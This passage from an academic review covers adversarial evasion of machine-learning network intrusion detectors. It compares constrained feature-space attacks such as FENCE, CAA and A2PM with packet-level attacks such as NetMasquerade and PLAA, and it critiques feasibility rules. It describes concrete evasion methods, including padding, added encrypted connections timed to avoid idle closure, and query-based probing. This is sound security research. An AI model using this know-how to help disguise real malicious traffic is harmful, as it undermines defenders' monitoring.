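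Suppose an attack changes the running example to 1,000 bytes over 5 seconds but leaves the derived columns at 500 bytes per packet and 2,500 bytes per second. The correct values are 100 and 200, so the penalty is 400 + 2,300 = 2,700, and the rate contributes 85% of it. If the tester first divides the two columns by their ranges of 1,500 and 100,000, the penalty is about 0.29, and the mean packet size contributes 92%. The choice of scale therefore affects which rule has the most influence on the search, and whether the goal of fooling the model has any.

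Penalties also rarely make an equation hold exactly. An attack can instead recompute derived columns at every step. When it raises the duration to 5 seconds, it sets bytes per second to 1,000 before calculating the next gradient, so the search works with values that the detector could receive. This weakens the attack much less than repairing the record at the end. When Zaro recomputed columns this way for eight arithmetic rules, the convolutional network's lowest detection rate at budgets up to 0.2 rose only from 90.9% to 94.3%.

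Evolutionary search needs no gradient. MoEvA2, from the 2021 framework, starts with many copies of the original valid record. In each generation, it combines columns from pairs of records and randomly changes some features the attacker controls. It then compares the candidates on the model's malicious score, the distance from the original and the total penalty. One candidate beats another if it is at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one. The attack succeeds when it finds a record with a score below the detection threshold, a distance within ε and a penalty of zero.

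On the 389 botnet records, MoEvA2 succeeded every time against the neural network, while C-PGD never produced a valid record. Against a random forest, MoEvA2 succeeded on only 5.41%.

### Adding botnet traffic with FENCE

FENCE, the 2019 method of Chernikova and Oprea, updates related features together. At each step it finds the changeable feature with the largest gradient. If that feature has no dependencies, FENCE changes it and returns the record to an L2 ball. Otherwise it changes one representative of the feature's group, such as the number of packets sent, and then updates the other features in the group. If the new record is too far from the original, FENCE halves the step and tries again.

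If FENCE raised the packet count in the running example from 10 to 12, the ratio rule would allow up to 18,000 bytes. It could then pick a byte count below that limit and recompute the mean.

Chernikova and Oprea tested this on CTU-13, a set of recordings of ordinary and botnet traffic from a Czech university network. They trained detectors on two recordings of the Neris botnet and tested them on a third. The first detector labelled single connections, and the attacker could change only the packets sent, bytes sent and duration. FENCE succeeded every time at an L2 distance of 2. But the detector was weak. Its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, was 0.70 out of a possible 1, and randomly chosen changes fooled it 73% of the time.

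The second detector had an F1 score of 0.97. It used 756 features that summarise a machine's traffic on each of 17 ports over one minute, such as the total bytes sent and the longest connection. The attacker could alter 432 of these features by opening extra connections. Before the attack, the detector identified 397 of the 407 malicious test examples. At a distance of 16, FENCE evaded it 99% of the time, while the random baselines did poorly.

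In one successful attack, FENCE added 12 TCP connections on port 443, which normally carries encrypted web traffic. The log entry for an added connection has 87 packets of 1,292 bytes over 432 seconds, or about one packet every five seconds. That is often enough to keep the monitor from closing the connection as idle. The attack leaves the botnet's own connections unchanged, so there is unusually good reason to think the traffic stays harmful.

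Chernikova and Oprea also compared FENCE with an attack that repairs dependent features only at the end. They used a different detector, which looked for malicious web domains in a company's logs. FENCE fooled it on 98.3% of 412 examples at a distance of 20, while the other attack fooled it on 2 of them.

FENCE's main drawback is the manual work it requires. For every new dataset, someone has to group the related features, choose a representative for each group and write the code that updates the group's other features. Later methods were meant to avoid this work by taking a list of rules and leaving the rest to a general search.

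### Joining a gradient attack to an evolutionary one

The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) first runs a fast gradient attack, then runs MoEvA2 on the records where the gradient attack failed.

CAPGD, the gradient part of CAA, improves on C-PGD in four ways. It begins with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, and it carries over part of the previous step as momentum. It also starts once from the original record and once from a random point within the perturbation budget, and it recomputes derived columns after every step. This recomputation can push a record outside the budget, so CAA checks the distance, the rules and the model's label again before it counts a success.

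The tests covered five neural-network designs on each of four datasets: CTU-13 and three others on phishing addresses, loans and intensive-care patients. CAA outperformed earlier attacks in 17 of the 20 combinations and ran up to five times faster than evolutionary search alone. On the loan data, it reduced one model's accuracy on the attacked class from 68.3% to zero.

Botnet traffic was much harder. The table gives the percentage of botnet records that each model still detected:

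| Model | No attack | CAPGD alone | CAA | CAA with ten times as many generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.1 |
| RLN | 97.8 | 97.8 | 94.0 | 0.0 |
| VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 | 0.2 |
| STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

CAPGD found no adversarial examples against any model. RLN looked almost as robust as TabTransformer when the search ran for the standard 100 generations, but it failed completely at 1,000. TabTransformer and STG withstood the longer search, though a different one might still succeed against them.

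To find out why the gradient attack, CAPGD, failed, Simonetto and colleagues split the 360 botnet rules into groups. Two of the rules are equations that each involve 90 features and require two sums of packet counts to match. Another 34 limit bytes per packet to 1,500, and the remaining 324 require one statistic not to exceed another, such as a minimum and its maximum. CAPGD cut VIME's detection rate from 95.1% to zero when only the 34 packet-size rules applied, but did not lower it when either equation applied alone.

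The repair step probably explains the failure on those equations. It can enforce a rule such as "bytes per second = bytes ÷ duration" by overwriting the single column on the left. When both sides are sums, there is no such column, so CAPGD has to make the two sums match exactly by following gradients. FENCE avoids the problem by adding whole connections, which changes all the related totals at once. The two studies used different models and budgets, so their success rates aren't directly comparable, but FENCE's 99% on the same 756 features suggests that using gradients did not in itself cause CAPGD's failure.

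CAA's search can also be less effective with a larger budget. On loan data, CAA reduced the STG model's accuracy to 38.5% with an L2 budget of 1, but only to 48.9% with a budget of 5. The larger budget allows every change the smaller one does, so a perfect search would do at least as well with it. Simonetto and colleagues note that range limits can conflict with rules between features and lead to invalid records when ε is large.

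Switching a one-hot category changes the input by an L2 distance of about 1.41, so CAA can't switch categories on the loan data within the standard budget of 0.5. The botnet table has counts of TCP and UDP connections instead of one-hot columns.

CAA quickly became a standard test. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, 2024) used it on more than 200 models, and *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) used it on tabular foundation models. One newer competitor, the method in *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025), fooled a neural network on loan data as often as earlier constrained attacks did, with much smaller constraint violations.

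In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) went back to repairing records at the end, but first used a version of PGD designed for tables, which leaves fewer broken rules to repair. Their solver also tries to preserve the misclassification. They report more adversarial examples that are both valid and successful than earlier attacks produced, so a final repair can work if the search leaves few rules broken. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses CaFA for its tests on tabular data.

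### Copying combinations from real attacks

Vitorino, Oliveira and Praça (2022) took a simpler approach in *Adaptative Perturbation Patterns*. Their method, A2PM, needs no gradient or equations. For each type of attack, it records which values occur in the data and uses them to make random changes.

A2PM changes numeric features using an "interval pattern". It finds the feature's smallest and largest values for that type of attack, picks a random fraction between 0.1 and 0.3, and adds or subtracts that fraction of the range. If durations ran from 0 to 100 seconds, the running example could gain between 10 and 30 seconds. The result can't leave the recorded range, and A2PM keeps integer features as whole numbers if the tester sets that option.

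A2PM changes categorical features with a "combination pattern", which replaces several features at once with a combination already present in the data. The tester can lock some of these features. If protocol and service were locked to TCP and http, A2PM would choose only among flags that occur with both. This respects implications between features without anyone writing them as rules, but it also rules out possible combinations that are absent from the data.

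Vitorino and colleagues tested A2PM on CIC-IDS2017 and on IoT-23, a dataset of malware traffic from connected devices. They kept the port and protocol fixed in both datasets, and also the service in IoT-23. The attack altered only malicious flows and ran for up to 50 rounds. On CIC-IDS2017, a neural network and a random forest each began with over 99% accuracy. A single round aimed at the benign label reduced accuracy by about 15% for the network and 33% for the forest, and both models ended with very low accuracy. On IoT-23, the network's accuracy did not fall below 50% until round 43, and the forest's levelled off at about 86%.

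To check realism, the researchers examined one randomly chosen flow from each dataset. A2PM's version of the IoT-23 flow looks realistic because its new connection state and history already appeared together in other flows from the same attack. JSMA, an adversarial method designed for images, assigned the flow to TCP and ICMP at once.

The CIC-IDS2017 example is a Slowloris flow, part of an attack that ties up a web server by holding connections open. A2PM made it last longer, which suits the attack, and Vitorino and colleagues judged the result to be valid traffic. But the numbers don't agree with one another:

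| | Original | After A2PM |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 109.0 seconds | 119.0 seconds |
| Packets per second | 0.0825 | 0.0429 |
| Mean gap between packets | 13.6 seconds | 19.4 seconds |
| Packets implied by the rate | 9.0 | 5.1 |
| Packets implied by the mean gap | 9.0 | 7.1 |

The last two rows follow from the others, since a flow with n packets has n − 1 gaps between them. The original record is consistent with 9 packets, but no packet count fits the altered one. The interval pattern caused this mismatch by changing each numeric column separately. Vitorino and colleagues describe the pattern as suitable for uncorrelated features, but they applied it to all 58 numeric columns in the dataset.

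Some of the same researchers later built AURORA, the 2026 tool of Silva and colleagues, which includes A2PM. A2PM made 84.5% of the 737 malicious flows look benign and took 0.16 seconds, while HopSkipJump with rounding made 48.3% look benign and took 163 seconds. That test used only four features and let A2PM change the protocol as well as the connection state. The median altered flow was about one category switch away from the original, so some of the successes may have depended on a protocol change that would break the attack. Silva and colleagues plan to enforce validity at each step of the search and add more rules about how features relate to each other.

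### When the rules are wrong

The main objection to this approach is that a record can pass every rule and still match no traffic that anyone could send. The rules for the running example accept a version with 2 packets and 1,000 bytes, although TCP normally exchanges three packets before a client's request. FENCE has no rule requiring integers, and Chernikova and Oprea's list of corrected values for one record includes 233.56 connections. In another of their examples, the attack makes a web domain look 3,616 days old instead of 349. They acknowledge that the attacker would have to register the domain and wait, which here means about nine years.

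The 12 extra connections in the botnet attack have a subtler problem. The log entry shows 87 packets sent and none received, but ordinary TCP software sends data only after the other side has replied. The attacker could write a program that skips this exchange, but a different detector might flag the unusual traffic. If the destination did reply, the counts of received packets would also change, but the attack left them unchanged.

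Rules can also be too strict. Simonetto and colleagues limit loan features to the range of values in the training data. Chernikova and Oprea do something similar for connection durations, but an attacker can hold a connection open for longer than any in the training set. A rule that web traffic must use TCP fits data simulated in 1998, but the newest version of HTTP runs over UDP.

Studies often enforce only some of the rules that make a record valid. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed 53 studies and found that 38 enforced basic structure such as ranges and encodings, 33 limited which features could change, and only 13 did both and also handled relationships between features. According to *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026), two recent network traffic studies that looked for a single change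 to fool a detector on many flows ignored protocol rules and dependencies between features.

Supporters of rules can reply that these mistakes are visible and fixable. Anyone who notices the two-packet web connection can add a minimum packet count, but there is no obvious way to build that knowledge into a distance limit. Ben-Tov and colleagues, who learn their rules from data, propose measuring both completeness (whether genuine records pass the rules) and soundness (whether impossible records fail them). Completeness is easy to check on unaltered traffic, and all of Zaro's clean test flows satisfied the eight arithmetic rules. Soundness is harder to check because it requires a collection of records known to be impossible.

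A tester can make the detector look weaker than it is by omitting a rule, or stronger by making one too strict. A cautious tester should therefore leave out a doubtful rule, or run the test with and without it. Supporters of the norm ball reason the same way when they call it a safe overestimate, but the argument is more convincing here because the tester can name each restriction and ask whether an attacker could get around it.

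Allowing only valid flow records does not ensure that an adversarial example is realistic. Vitorino's thesis, *Realistic Adversarial Machine Learning to improve Network Intrusion Detection* (2023), stresses that fooling a model does not guarantee a successful cyberattack, because the altered flow must also fit the kind of attack it belongs to. Keeping the port fixed helps, but no one can confirm from a table row that the exploit still runs. Chernikova and Oprea define a feasible record as one that some raw traffic would produce. Rules can exclude records that no traffic could produce, but proving that a record is feasible requires constructing the traffic.

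## The case for changing the traffic itself

Some researchers therefore alter the packets themselves. They argue that an attack shows a practical weakness only if someone changes the traffic, runs it through the feature extractor (the software that turns packets into table columns) and finds that the detector labels the new record benign. The tester then needs no rules about which rows are valid, because the extractor computes every column from actual packets.

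Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) give the theory behind this view in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. They fooled an Android malware detector in their experiments, but their definitions apply to any detector whose inputs summarise a real object.

### From a record back to packets

Let z be a sequence of packets and x the flow record that the extractor computes from it. Pierazzi and colleagues write φ(z) = x and call φ the feature mapping. A feature-space attack finds a change δ such that the detector misclassifies x + δ. To carry it out, the attacker needs packets z′ with φ(z′) = x + δ, but φ usually has no inverse for computing them.

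The running example shows two reasons for this. Ten packets of 500 bytes give the same packet count, byte count and mean as one packet of 1,400 bytes and nine of 400, so a record does not determine its packets. And no set of packets can produce a record with 10 packets, 5,000 bytes and a mean of 450, because the mean would have to be 500. Extractors also tend to be non-differentiable because packet counts change in whole numbers, so PGD can't follow the gradient from the record back to the traffic.

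The attacker has to search among changes to the packets instead. If T is such a change, the aim is to minimise f(φ(T(z))), where f is the detector's malicious score minus its benign score. The attack succeeds when f falls below zero. Pierazzi and colleagues require T to satisfy four kinds of constraint:

| Constraint | What the tester has to settle | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | what the attacker can change | the client's packet sizes and delays |
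| Preserved semantics | whether the altered object still does what the original did | the exploit still works |
| Plausibility | whether it looks genuine to a person | an analyst who opens the packet recording sees nothing odd |
| Robustness to preprocessing | whether the change survives steps that involve no machine learning | a proxy in front of the monitor doesn't strip the change out |

No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues define preserved semantics by a set of tests that the original and altered versions must both pass. For the running example, the natural test is to send the altered traffic to an isolated copy of the vulnerable server and see whether the exploit still works.

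### One action that moves several columns

Suppose the attacker adds 1,000 bytes of padding, spread over the ten packets, without changing the connection's duration or the server's replies. The last column uses the same scaling ranges as before, 0 to 100,000 for bytes and bytes per second and 0 to 1,500 for bytes per packet.

| Column | Original | Padded | Change on the 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
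| Protocol | TCP | TCP | 0 |
| Service | http | http | 0 |
| Packets | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Bytes | 5,000 | 6,000 | +0.010 |
| Duration | 2 seconds | 2 seconds | 0 |
| Bytes per packet | 500 | 600 | +0.067 |
| Bytes per second | 2,500 | 3,000 | +0.005 |

If the attacker was only trying to raise the byte count, the other two changes are what Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features, written η. The detector receives x + δ + η, where δ is the extra 1,000 bytes and η is the extra 100 bytes per packet and 500 bytes per second.

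Side effects can cancel an attack. For example, a linear detector might compute its benign score with weights of +3 on bytes, −1 on bytes per packet and +1 on bytes per second. Raising the byte count alone by 0.010 would add 0.030 to that score. But the padding also raises bytes per packet by 0.067 and bytes per second by 0.005, so the score changes by 0.030 − 0.067 + 0.005 = −0.032 and the flow looks more malicious.

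If the attacker instead sends the same 1,000 bytes as five extra packets of 200 bytes, the flow has the same byte count but 15 packets with a mean of 400 bytes. The benign score then rises by 0.030 + 0.067 + 0.005 = 0.102, assuming the packet count itself has no weight. In practice the server would probably acknowledge some of the new packets, which would change the counts again in a way the attacker can't fully predict.

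An L-infinity ball lets these columns change independently. With ε = 0.05, it excludes the padded record, because the mean has moved by 0.067. Padding moves the record along a single line, since b extra bytes always add b/10 to the mean and b/2 to the rate. The ball contains this line only up to 750 bytes of padding. Padding can't reach any other points in the ball, though other actions might.

Pierazzi and colleagues show that if a feature-space attack pushes the classifier's score as far as its constraints allow, the corresponding traffic can at best match that score. If the attack only just crosses the decision boundary, the side effects of changing the traffic may help or hurt it.

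They also prove that altered traffic can fool the detector only if some permitted change to the features does. A thorough feature-space search that finds nothing would therefore rule out attacks with real traffic. But this holds only if the permitted set includes every record the attacker's traffic could produce, and norm balls usually don't. The converse requires the stronger assumption that the attacker can produce every permitted change exactly. An attacker can do this with pixels, but padding packets to change the byte count also changes the mean packet size.

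### The categories a sender can choose

Padding leaves protocol and service alone, and most other changes to the size or timing of packets do too. Whether the attacker could also switch a category depends on the attack:

| Attack | Protocol | Service | Connection-state flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit against a web server | fixed, since the server listens for TCP | limited to ports where the vulnerable server listens | partly free, but the connection has to open successfully |
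| Malware contacting the attacker's own server | free, within what the firewall allows | free, within what the firewall allows | mostly free, since the attacker runs both ends |
| Data hidden in name lookups | UDP or TCP | fixed | depends partly on the name server |
| Scan for open ports | depends on what the attacker is looking for | fixed by the ports under examination | mostly set by the targets' replies |

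In the running example, the exploit therefore rules out the flags for unanswered and rejected connections. The client can still choose between an orderly close and an abrupt reset, which give different flags. So of the three categorical features in NSL-KDD, the attacker has some choice over the flag and little or none over the protocol and service. How much control the attacker has over the service value also depends on the monitor, because some monitors infer the service from the port and others from the content.

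*Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (2026) sorts features into three groups by how far an attacker can change them. Its examples of features an attacker controls directly are the gaps between packets and the number of packets sent, both numeric. Most published attacks on traffic also change features like these and keep the protocol fixed. This makes the 84 one-hot columns of NSL-KDD seem a poor target for a limited perturbation budget, but it also means that these studies provide little evidence about malware that can switch protocols.

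### Packet-level attacks from 2025 and 2026

*A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the detector's model, features or training data, and learns only whether traffic gets through. The attack system, NetMasquerade, first trains a neural network on packet sizes and delays in public recordings of ordinary traffic. A second network learns by trial and error which parts of a malicious flow to replace, and the first fills in benign-looking values. Training penalizes the second network for straying far from the original flow or weakening the attack.

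NetMasquerade's attack success rate was above 96.65% across 80 scenarios and six detection methods, one of which has certified robustness, and it needed no more than ten steps per flow. It uses a penalty to discourage changes that weaken the attack, which is less convincing evidence that the attack still works than a successful exploit would be. But it changes the packets themselves, and the attacker's knowledge is about as limited as it can be.

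The feedback depends on where the detector sits. Liu and colleagues assume it sits in the traffic's path and drops traffic it classifies as malicious, so the attacker can infer from a destination's reply that a test flow got through. A detector that inspects a copy of the traffic and only raises alerts would not provide this feedback. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*, rate query-based methods as low in real-world feasibility because they need many queries, which defenders can easily notice.

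You, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *PLAA*, also use trial-and-error learning, but their attacker gets more feedback, since the reward uses the detector's class probabilities. At each step, the attack chooses a packet's header length, payload length, flags and delay, then recomputes the flow's columns. It can lengthen packets but never shorten them, and it keeps the original flags and addresses. They tested it against two neural networks and four simpler models:

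| Attack type | Detected flows that then evaded | Average change in traffic rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slow denial of service | 87–94% | 33–63% |
| Password guessing | 90–97% | 40–76% |
| Network probes | 88–96% | 27–39% |
| "Generic" attacks in UNSW-NB15 | 90–97% | 14–39% |
| Random malformed requests | 91–96% | 5–28% |

The ranges cover the six detectors. You and colleagues preserve function by rules, such as a low rate for slow denial of service and a high rate for password guessing. They report no test in which an altered attack reached a live target, which matters because the changes in rate are large. They acknowledge that padding raises the rate of slow denial-of-service traffic, which conflicts with how that attack works, and that slowing down password guessing may help it evade detection. Their method can also add flags, but its reward formula has no term for them, so a reset flag that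 ended the connection early would carry no direct penalty.

The results on NSL-KDD also raise the question of how some of the dataset's columns were computed. Failed logins and recent connections to the same host, for example, depend on information that the four packet properties don't contain, so those properties alone aren't enough to recompute a whole record.

*NetGuise* (2026) includes a test on a software network, in which a replay tool sent all 411 packets of the altered traffic without a failure. The researchers also replayed unaltered flows as a control, and only 3.2% of those evaded the classifier, so the network was not causing the evasion. This is a good control that feature-space studies can't run. But a replay tool sends recorded packets regardless of how the other side responds, so a successful replay shows that the network can carry the packets, not that the attack would still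 work against a server.

Converting adversarial examples into packets can also destroy the attack. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bunzel and Siwakoti, 2026) studies PANDA, an earlier method that represents 235 packets as a black-and-white image with one row per packet and one column per bit. Each row can be decoded back into a packet, and PANDA can run FGSM on the 32 bits that hold the time since the previous packet. The altered images clearly shifted the detector's score in memory, but after Bunzel and Siwakoti saved them as packet recordings and read them back, the scores returned almost to their original malicious values.

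They attribute this to rounding, because a recording stores times in whole microseconds and its timestamps have to move forward. Fractional bits may also play a part. The attack used ε = 0.5, so a bit that changes from 0 or 1 lands on 0.5, and saving the packet forces it back to 0 or 1. This is the same problem as a fractional protocol value, and it occurs even though researchers designed this method to be reversible.

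*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) concludes from the theory of Pierazzi and colleagues that feature-space success rates systematically overestimate what attackers can achieve. This holds when feature-space attacks and attacks on the traffic itself face the same limits, but not necessarily when a small ε rules out feasible changes such as long pauses. The paper also describes a harder setting, where the attacker can modify only outgoing packets as they leave. An earlier attack of this kind predicted how the flow's features would develop and evaded most of the classifiers tested at least 64.2% of the time.

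### NetDiffuser changes features, not packets

*NetDiffuser* (Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) edits flow features and produces no packets, although its title includes the phrase "Diffusion-Generated Adversarial Traffic". The attacker has full access to the model. A diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data, generates the altered record in many small steps, and an attack such as FGSM or PGD adjusts selected features during those steps.

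Kumar and colleagues choose those features by grouping correlated columns and attacking only the ones left over, which gave 16 features on UNSW-NB15 and 30 on CIC-IDS2017. One example is the size of the smallest packet sent. They acknowledge that changing it can affect the mean packet length, but consider the correlation weak enough. Correlation across a dataset is a poor guide here because the dependence within a single flow is exact. If the smallest packet grows from 40 bytes to 60 and nothing else changes, the flow's total grows by at least 20 bytes.

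The headline result is a success rate up to 29.93 percentage points higher than that of ordinary attacks. Kumar and colleagues measure success after a filter called MANDA has tried to remove adversarial examples, and the accuracy figures before and after that filter tell different stories:

| Dataset and attack | Accuracy with no attack | After the attack | After the attack and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
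| UNSW-NB15, FGSM | 89.1% | 16.4% | 62.2% |
| UNSW-NB15, NetDiffuser with FGSM | 89.1% | 65.7% | 46.8% |
| CICDDoS2019, FGSM | 99.8% | 66.0% | 94.3% |
| CICDDoS2019, NetDiffuser with FGSM | 99.8% | 97.4% | 64.4% |

The 29.93-point difference comes from the CICDDoS2019 rows, where the success rates were 35.51% and 5.58%. In that test, NetDiffuser lowered the detector's own accuracy by 2.4 points, and the filter lowered it by another 33. Most of the reported success therefore comes from the filtering step. For an operator without the filter, plain FGSM would be a far greater threat than NetDiffuser if FGSM's records could exist as traffic.

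Kumar and colleagues use statistical distances and a manual check of some examples to argue that their altered records are realistic. In most tests, these records are much closer to the original data than FGSM's are. But records can resemble real ones on average without being the output of an extractor, so NetDiffuser's results are best read as evidence about a model and a filter.

### Cost, extractors and untried changes

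The most common objection to traffic-level tests is the work they require. In *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, a study of Android malware, Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022) note that changing a real object takes domain expertise and that a careless change can break it. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* uses constrained feature changes to avoid a full traffic-level implementation.

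Automation reduces some of this effort. Pierazzi and colleagues needed only minutes per Android app, and NetMasquerade can transform about 4,200 packets per second. But those figures cover only altering the app or packets. For network attacks, much of the work is in running vulnerable machines and checking that each attack still succeeds, and the published studies save effort mostly by skipping that work.

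Results also depend on the extractor. Suppose the attacker inserts a 58-second pause halfway through the running example. One extractor records a single flow of 60 seconds at 83 bytes per second. Another closes a flow after 30 seconds of silence, so it records two flows, each with 5 packets and 2,500 bytes over about one second. Both flows keep the original rate of about 2,500 bytes per second, so the slow rate that was supposed to fool the detector never appears.

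Different definitions of a column cause the same problem. You et al. lengthen packet headers, which would change Zeek's byte counts that include headers but not the pair that excludes them. A tester who has saved the altered packets can run them through a second extractor in minutes, but an altered row of features can't be moved to another extractor's table.

The objection about coverage is harder to answer. Attacks on real traffic can prove that a detector has a weakness, but they can't show how it would handle changes nobody tried. A detector that catches attacks disguised with padding and delays may still miss one split across several connections.

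Human attackers are one way to widen the search. *StealthCup* (2025) describes a competition in which skilled teams attack isolated copies of a company and industrial network and try to reach set objectives with as few detections as possible. Alerts don't block the teams, and the organisers record all packets. Because teams have to reach their objectives, the competition also tests whether their attacks work. It still can't show that no other attack exists. That requires an exact feature-space search over a set that covers everything the attacker could send, and Zaro's search is the closest example so far.

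### How real attackers evade detectors

Researchers also disagree about whether a test should use gradients at all. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023) that researchers study sophisticated algorithms while real attackers mostly use simple, familiar tricks. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples.

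They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022 the system was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found decades-old evasion techniques.

A 2021 phishing competition supports the same conclusion. Teams had to evade a detector with as few queries as possible, and the first- and third-placed teams, which used 320 and 608 queries, relied only on their knowledge of the field. The winners were also the last to submit, so they may have saved queries by spending more of their own time. Apruzzese and colleagues complain that researchers rarely account for this human effort. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave any cost in dollars.

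Their last case is Facebook's spam detection. Fooling one model is not enough to get spam through, because the system passes events through several layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning layer at the bottom.

None of this evidence concerns network traffic, and the researchers say of their main claim, "We cannot prove it (yet)". The phishing sample consists of pages that made the detector uncertain, so it would leave out any page that fooled the detector completely. Incident databases have a similar gap because an organisation can't report an evasion it never noticed.

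*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks, mainly from a catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE, and finds that academics carried out some of them without malice. Those cases prove that the attacks are possible, but not that a criminal would bother with them.

Attackers who never compute gradients may still find the weaknesses that gradients reveal. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best, making more attempts instead of using a gradient. A defender can therefore use gradients to find weak points quickly without assuming that attackers use them too.

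The argument of Apruzzese et al. also counts against some traffic-level research. You et al. train their attack for 4,000 episodes, so it is far from simple, even though it works on packets. If attackers behave on networks as they do in phishing, an operator should first test plain changes such as padding, pauses and extra connections, without optimisation.

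## Do feasibility constraints make detectors harder to evade?

Feasibility constraints only remove options, so they can't make evasion easier for a perfect attacker, but researchers disagree about how much they help the defender. Of two studies that share three authors, the 2020 study found that constraints do not make intrusion detectors robust, and the 2021 study found that they do.

A high success rate is stronger evidence that a detector is vulnerable than a low one is that it is robust. If an attack obeys a set of constraints and evades the detector on 95% of malicious records, then at least 95% of those records can be altered to evade it within those constraints. If the attack succeeds on only 20%, the other 80% may be safe, or the attack may have been too weak to find changes that would work.

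### Building protocol rules into the attack

In their 2020 study, Sheatsley and colleagues expected constraints to protect detectors. They organised their rules around "primary features", whose values limit what other features can be. On NSL-KDD the primary feature is the protocol, and the rule for TCP has this form:

protocol = TCP ⇒ (x₁ ∈ Y₁) and (x₂ ∈ Y₂) and … and (xₙ ∈ Yₙ)

Here Yᵢ is the set of values that feature i may take in a TCP record. The researchers allowed a value with a protocol if at least one training record contains both. TCP records can use 112 columns, UDP records 27 and ICMP records 29.

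Their attack adapts JSMA, which uses the model's gradients to rank columns by how strongly changing each one would push a record towards a chosen class, in this case "benign". JSMA changes the top-ranked column, ranks the columns again, and repeats until the model classifies the record as benign or too many columns have changed. The adapted version can raise or lower each column, and checks the record against the protocol rules after every change.

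In the paper's example, a UDP record has the service "tftp_u", a simple form of file transfer. The attack finds that changing the service to "ftp" would help most, but "ftp" occurs only with TCP. It therefore makes the following changes:

1. It sets the service to "ftp".
2. It switches the protocol from UDP to TCP.
3. It sets every column that TCP records can't use to 0, including "tftp_u".
4. It limits later changes to columns that TCP records can use.

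The attack succeeded on 99% to 100% of the NSL-KDD records it tried and 100% of the UNSW-NB15 records, against five neural networks per dataset. For one of the NSL-KDD networks, it changed about four of 123 columns on average. Success rates on two image datasets without feasibility constraints were 94% to 100%. The researchers concluded that constraints do not appear to make a domain robust. Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues repeated that conclusion for network intrusion detection in *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022), after the contrary study had appeared.

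The comparison with images doesn't isolate the effect of the feasibility rules, because image and traffic models also differ in accuracy and number of inputs. The study doesn't report the same attack on NSL-KDD without the rules, but removing them could hardly have raised a success rate that was already near 100%.

A bigger problem is that the detectors were weak. In one NSL-KDD test, 2,532 of 6,416 malicious records (39%) passed as benign before anyone altered them, which left 3,884 for the attack to alter. An operator would want to know whether the attack also evades a detector that catches nearly all unaltered malicious traffic.

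The rules were also loose, because they link each feature to the protocol but not to other features. Nearly all the successful NSL-KDD examples changed the service to IRC, a chat system, and raised a count of operations on access-control files. Both values are allowed with TCP, and no rule checks whether the combination makes sense. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the rules also omit mathematical dependencies between columns.

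The published pseudocode may allow two services at once. It clears the old service when the protocol changes, but a switch from http to IRC stays within TCP, and no listed step sets http to 0. The paper's text describes such a change as a switch, so the actual code may set http to 0 elsewhere.

### Five random features

Sheatsley and colleagues knew that a changed record might no longer describe a working attack. They considered this too hard to test directly on NSL-KDD, because modern hardware and software would behave differently from the machines in the original simulation. Instead, they kept random sets of features unchanged, reasoning that if evasion still worked, it would also work when the features the attack depends on were kept unchanged.

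One experiment tested 55,723 sets of attacker-controlled features on each of 317 malicious records that the detector classified with high confidence, producing 17.7 million altered records. The attack's success rate began to fall when the attacker controlled only about 12 of the 41 original features, and it was slightly below 50% with five.

A random set of five features includes protocol, service or flag only about a third of the time. Direct changes to these three therefore can't explain the whole result, even if every such set succeeded. But the pseudocode removes frozen features only from the initial search. It doesn't check whether the protocol is frozen before switching it to satisfy a rule, so some successes may include changes the test was supposed to forbid.

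Random sets are also a poor model of what an attacker controls. Nineteen of the 41 features summarise other recent connections, and an attacker who sends one exploit can't set those freely. A real attack also depends on specific features. An exploit against a web server needs a particular combination of protocol and service, and freezing five unrelated columns is little evidence of what happens when those two stay fixed.

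In the researchers' own results, restricting the attacker to five features cut the success rate roughly in half. This is evidence against their inference that stricter constraints would have little effect.

### Learning rules with Valiant's algorithm

*On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) learned more general rules from data and applied them after the attack finished. The rules came from Valiant's algorithm, which starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes each rule that a genuine record breaks.

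Their example has two protocols and three services. SSH, used for remote logins, runs over TCP. NTP, which synchronises clocks, runs over UDP. DNS, which looks up domain names, can use either. Suppose the data contain four records: TCP with SSH, TCP with DNS, UDP with DNS, and UDP with NTP.

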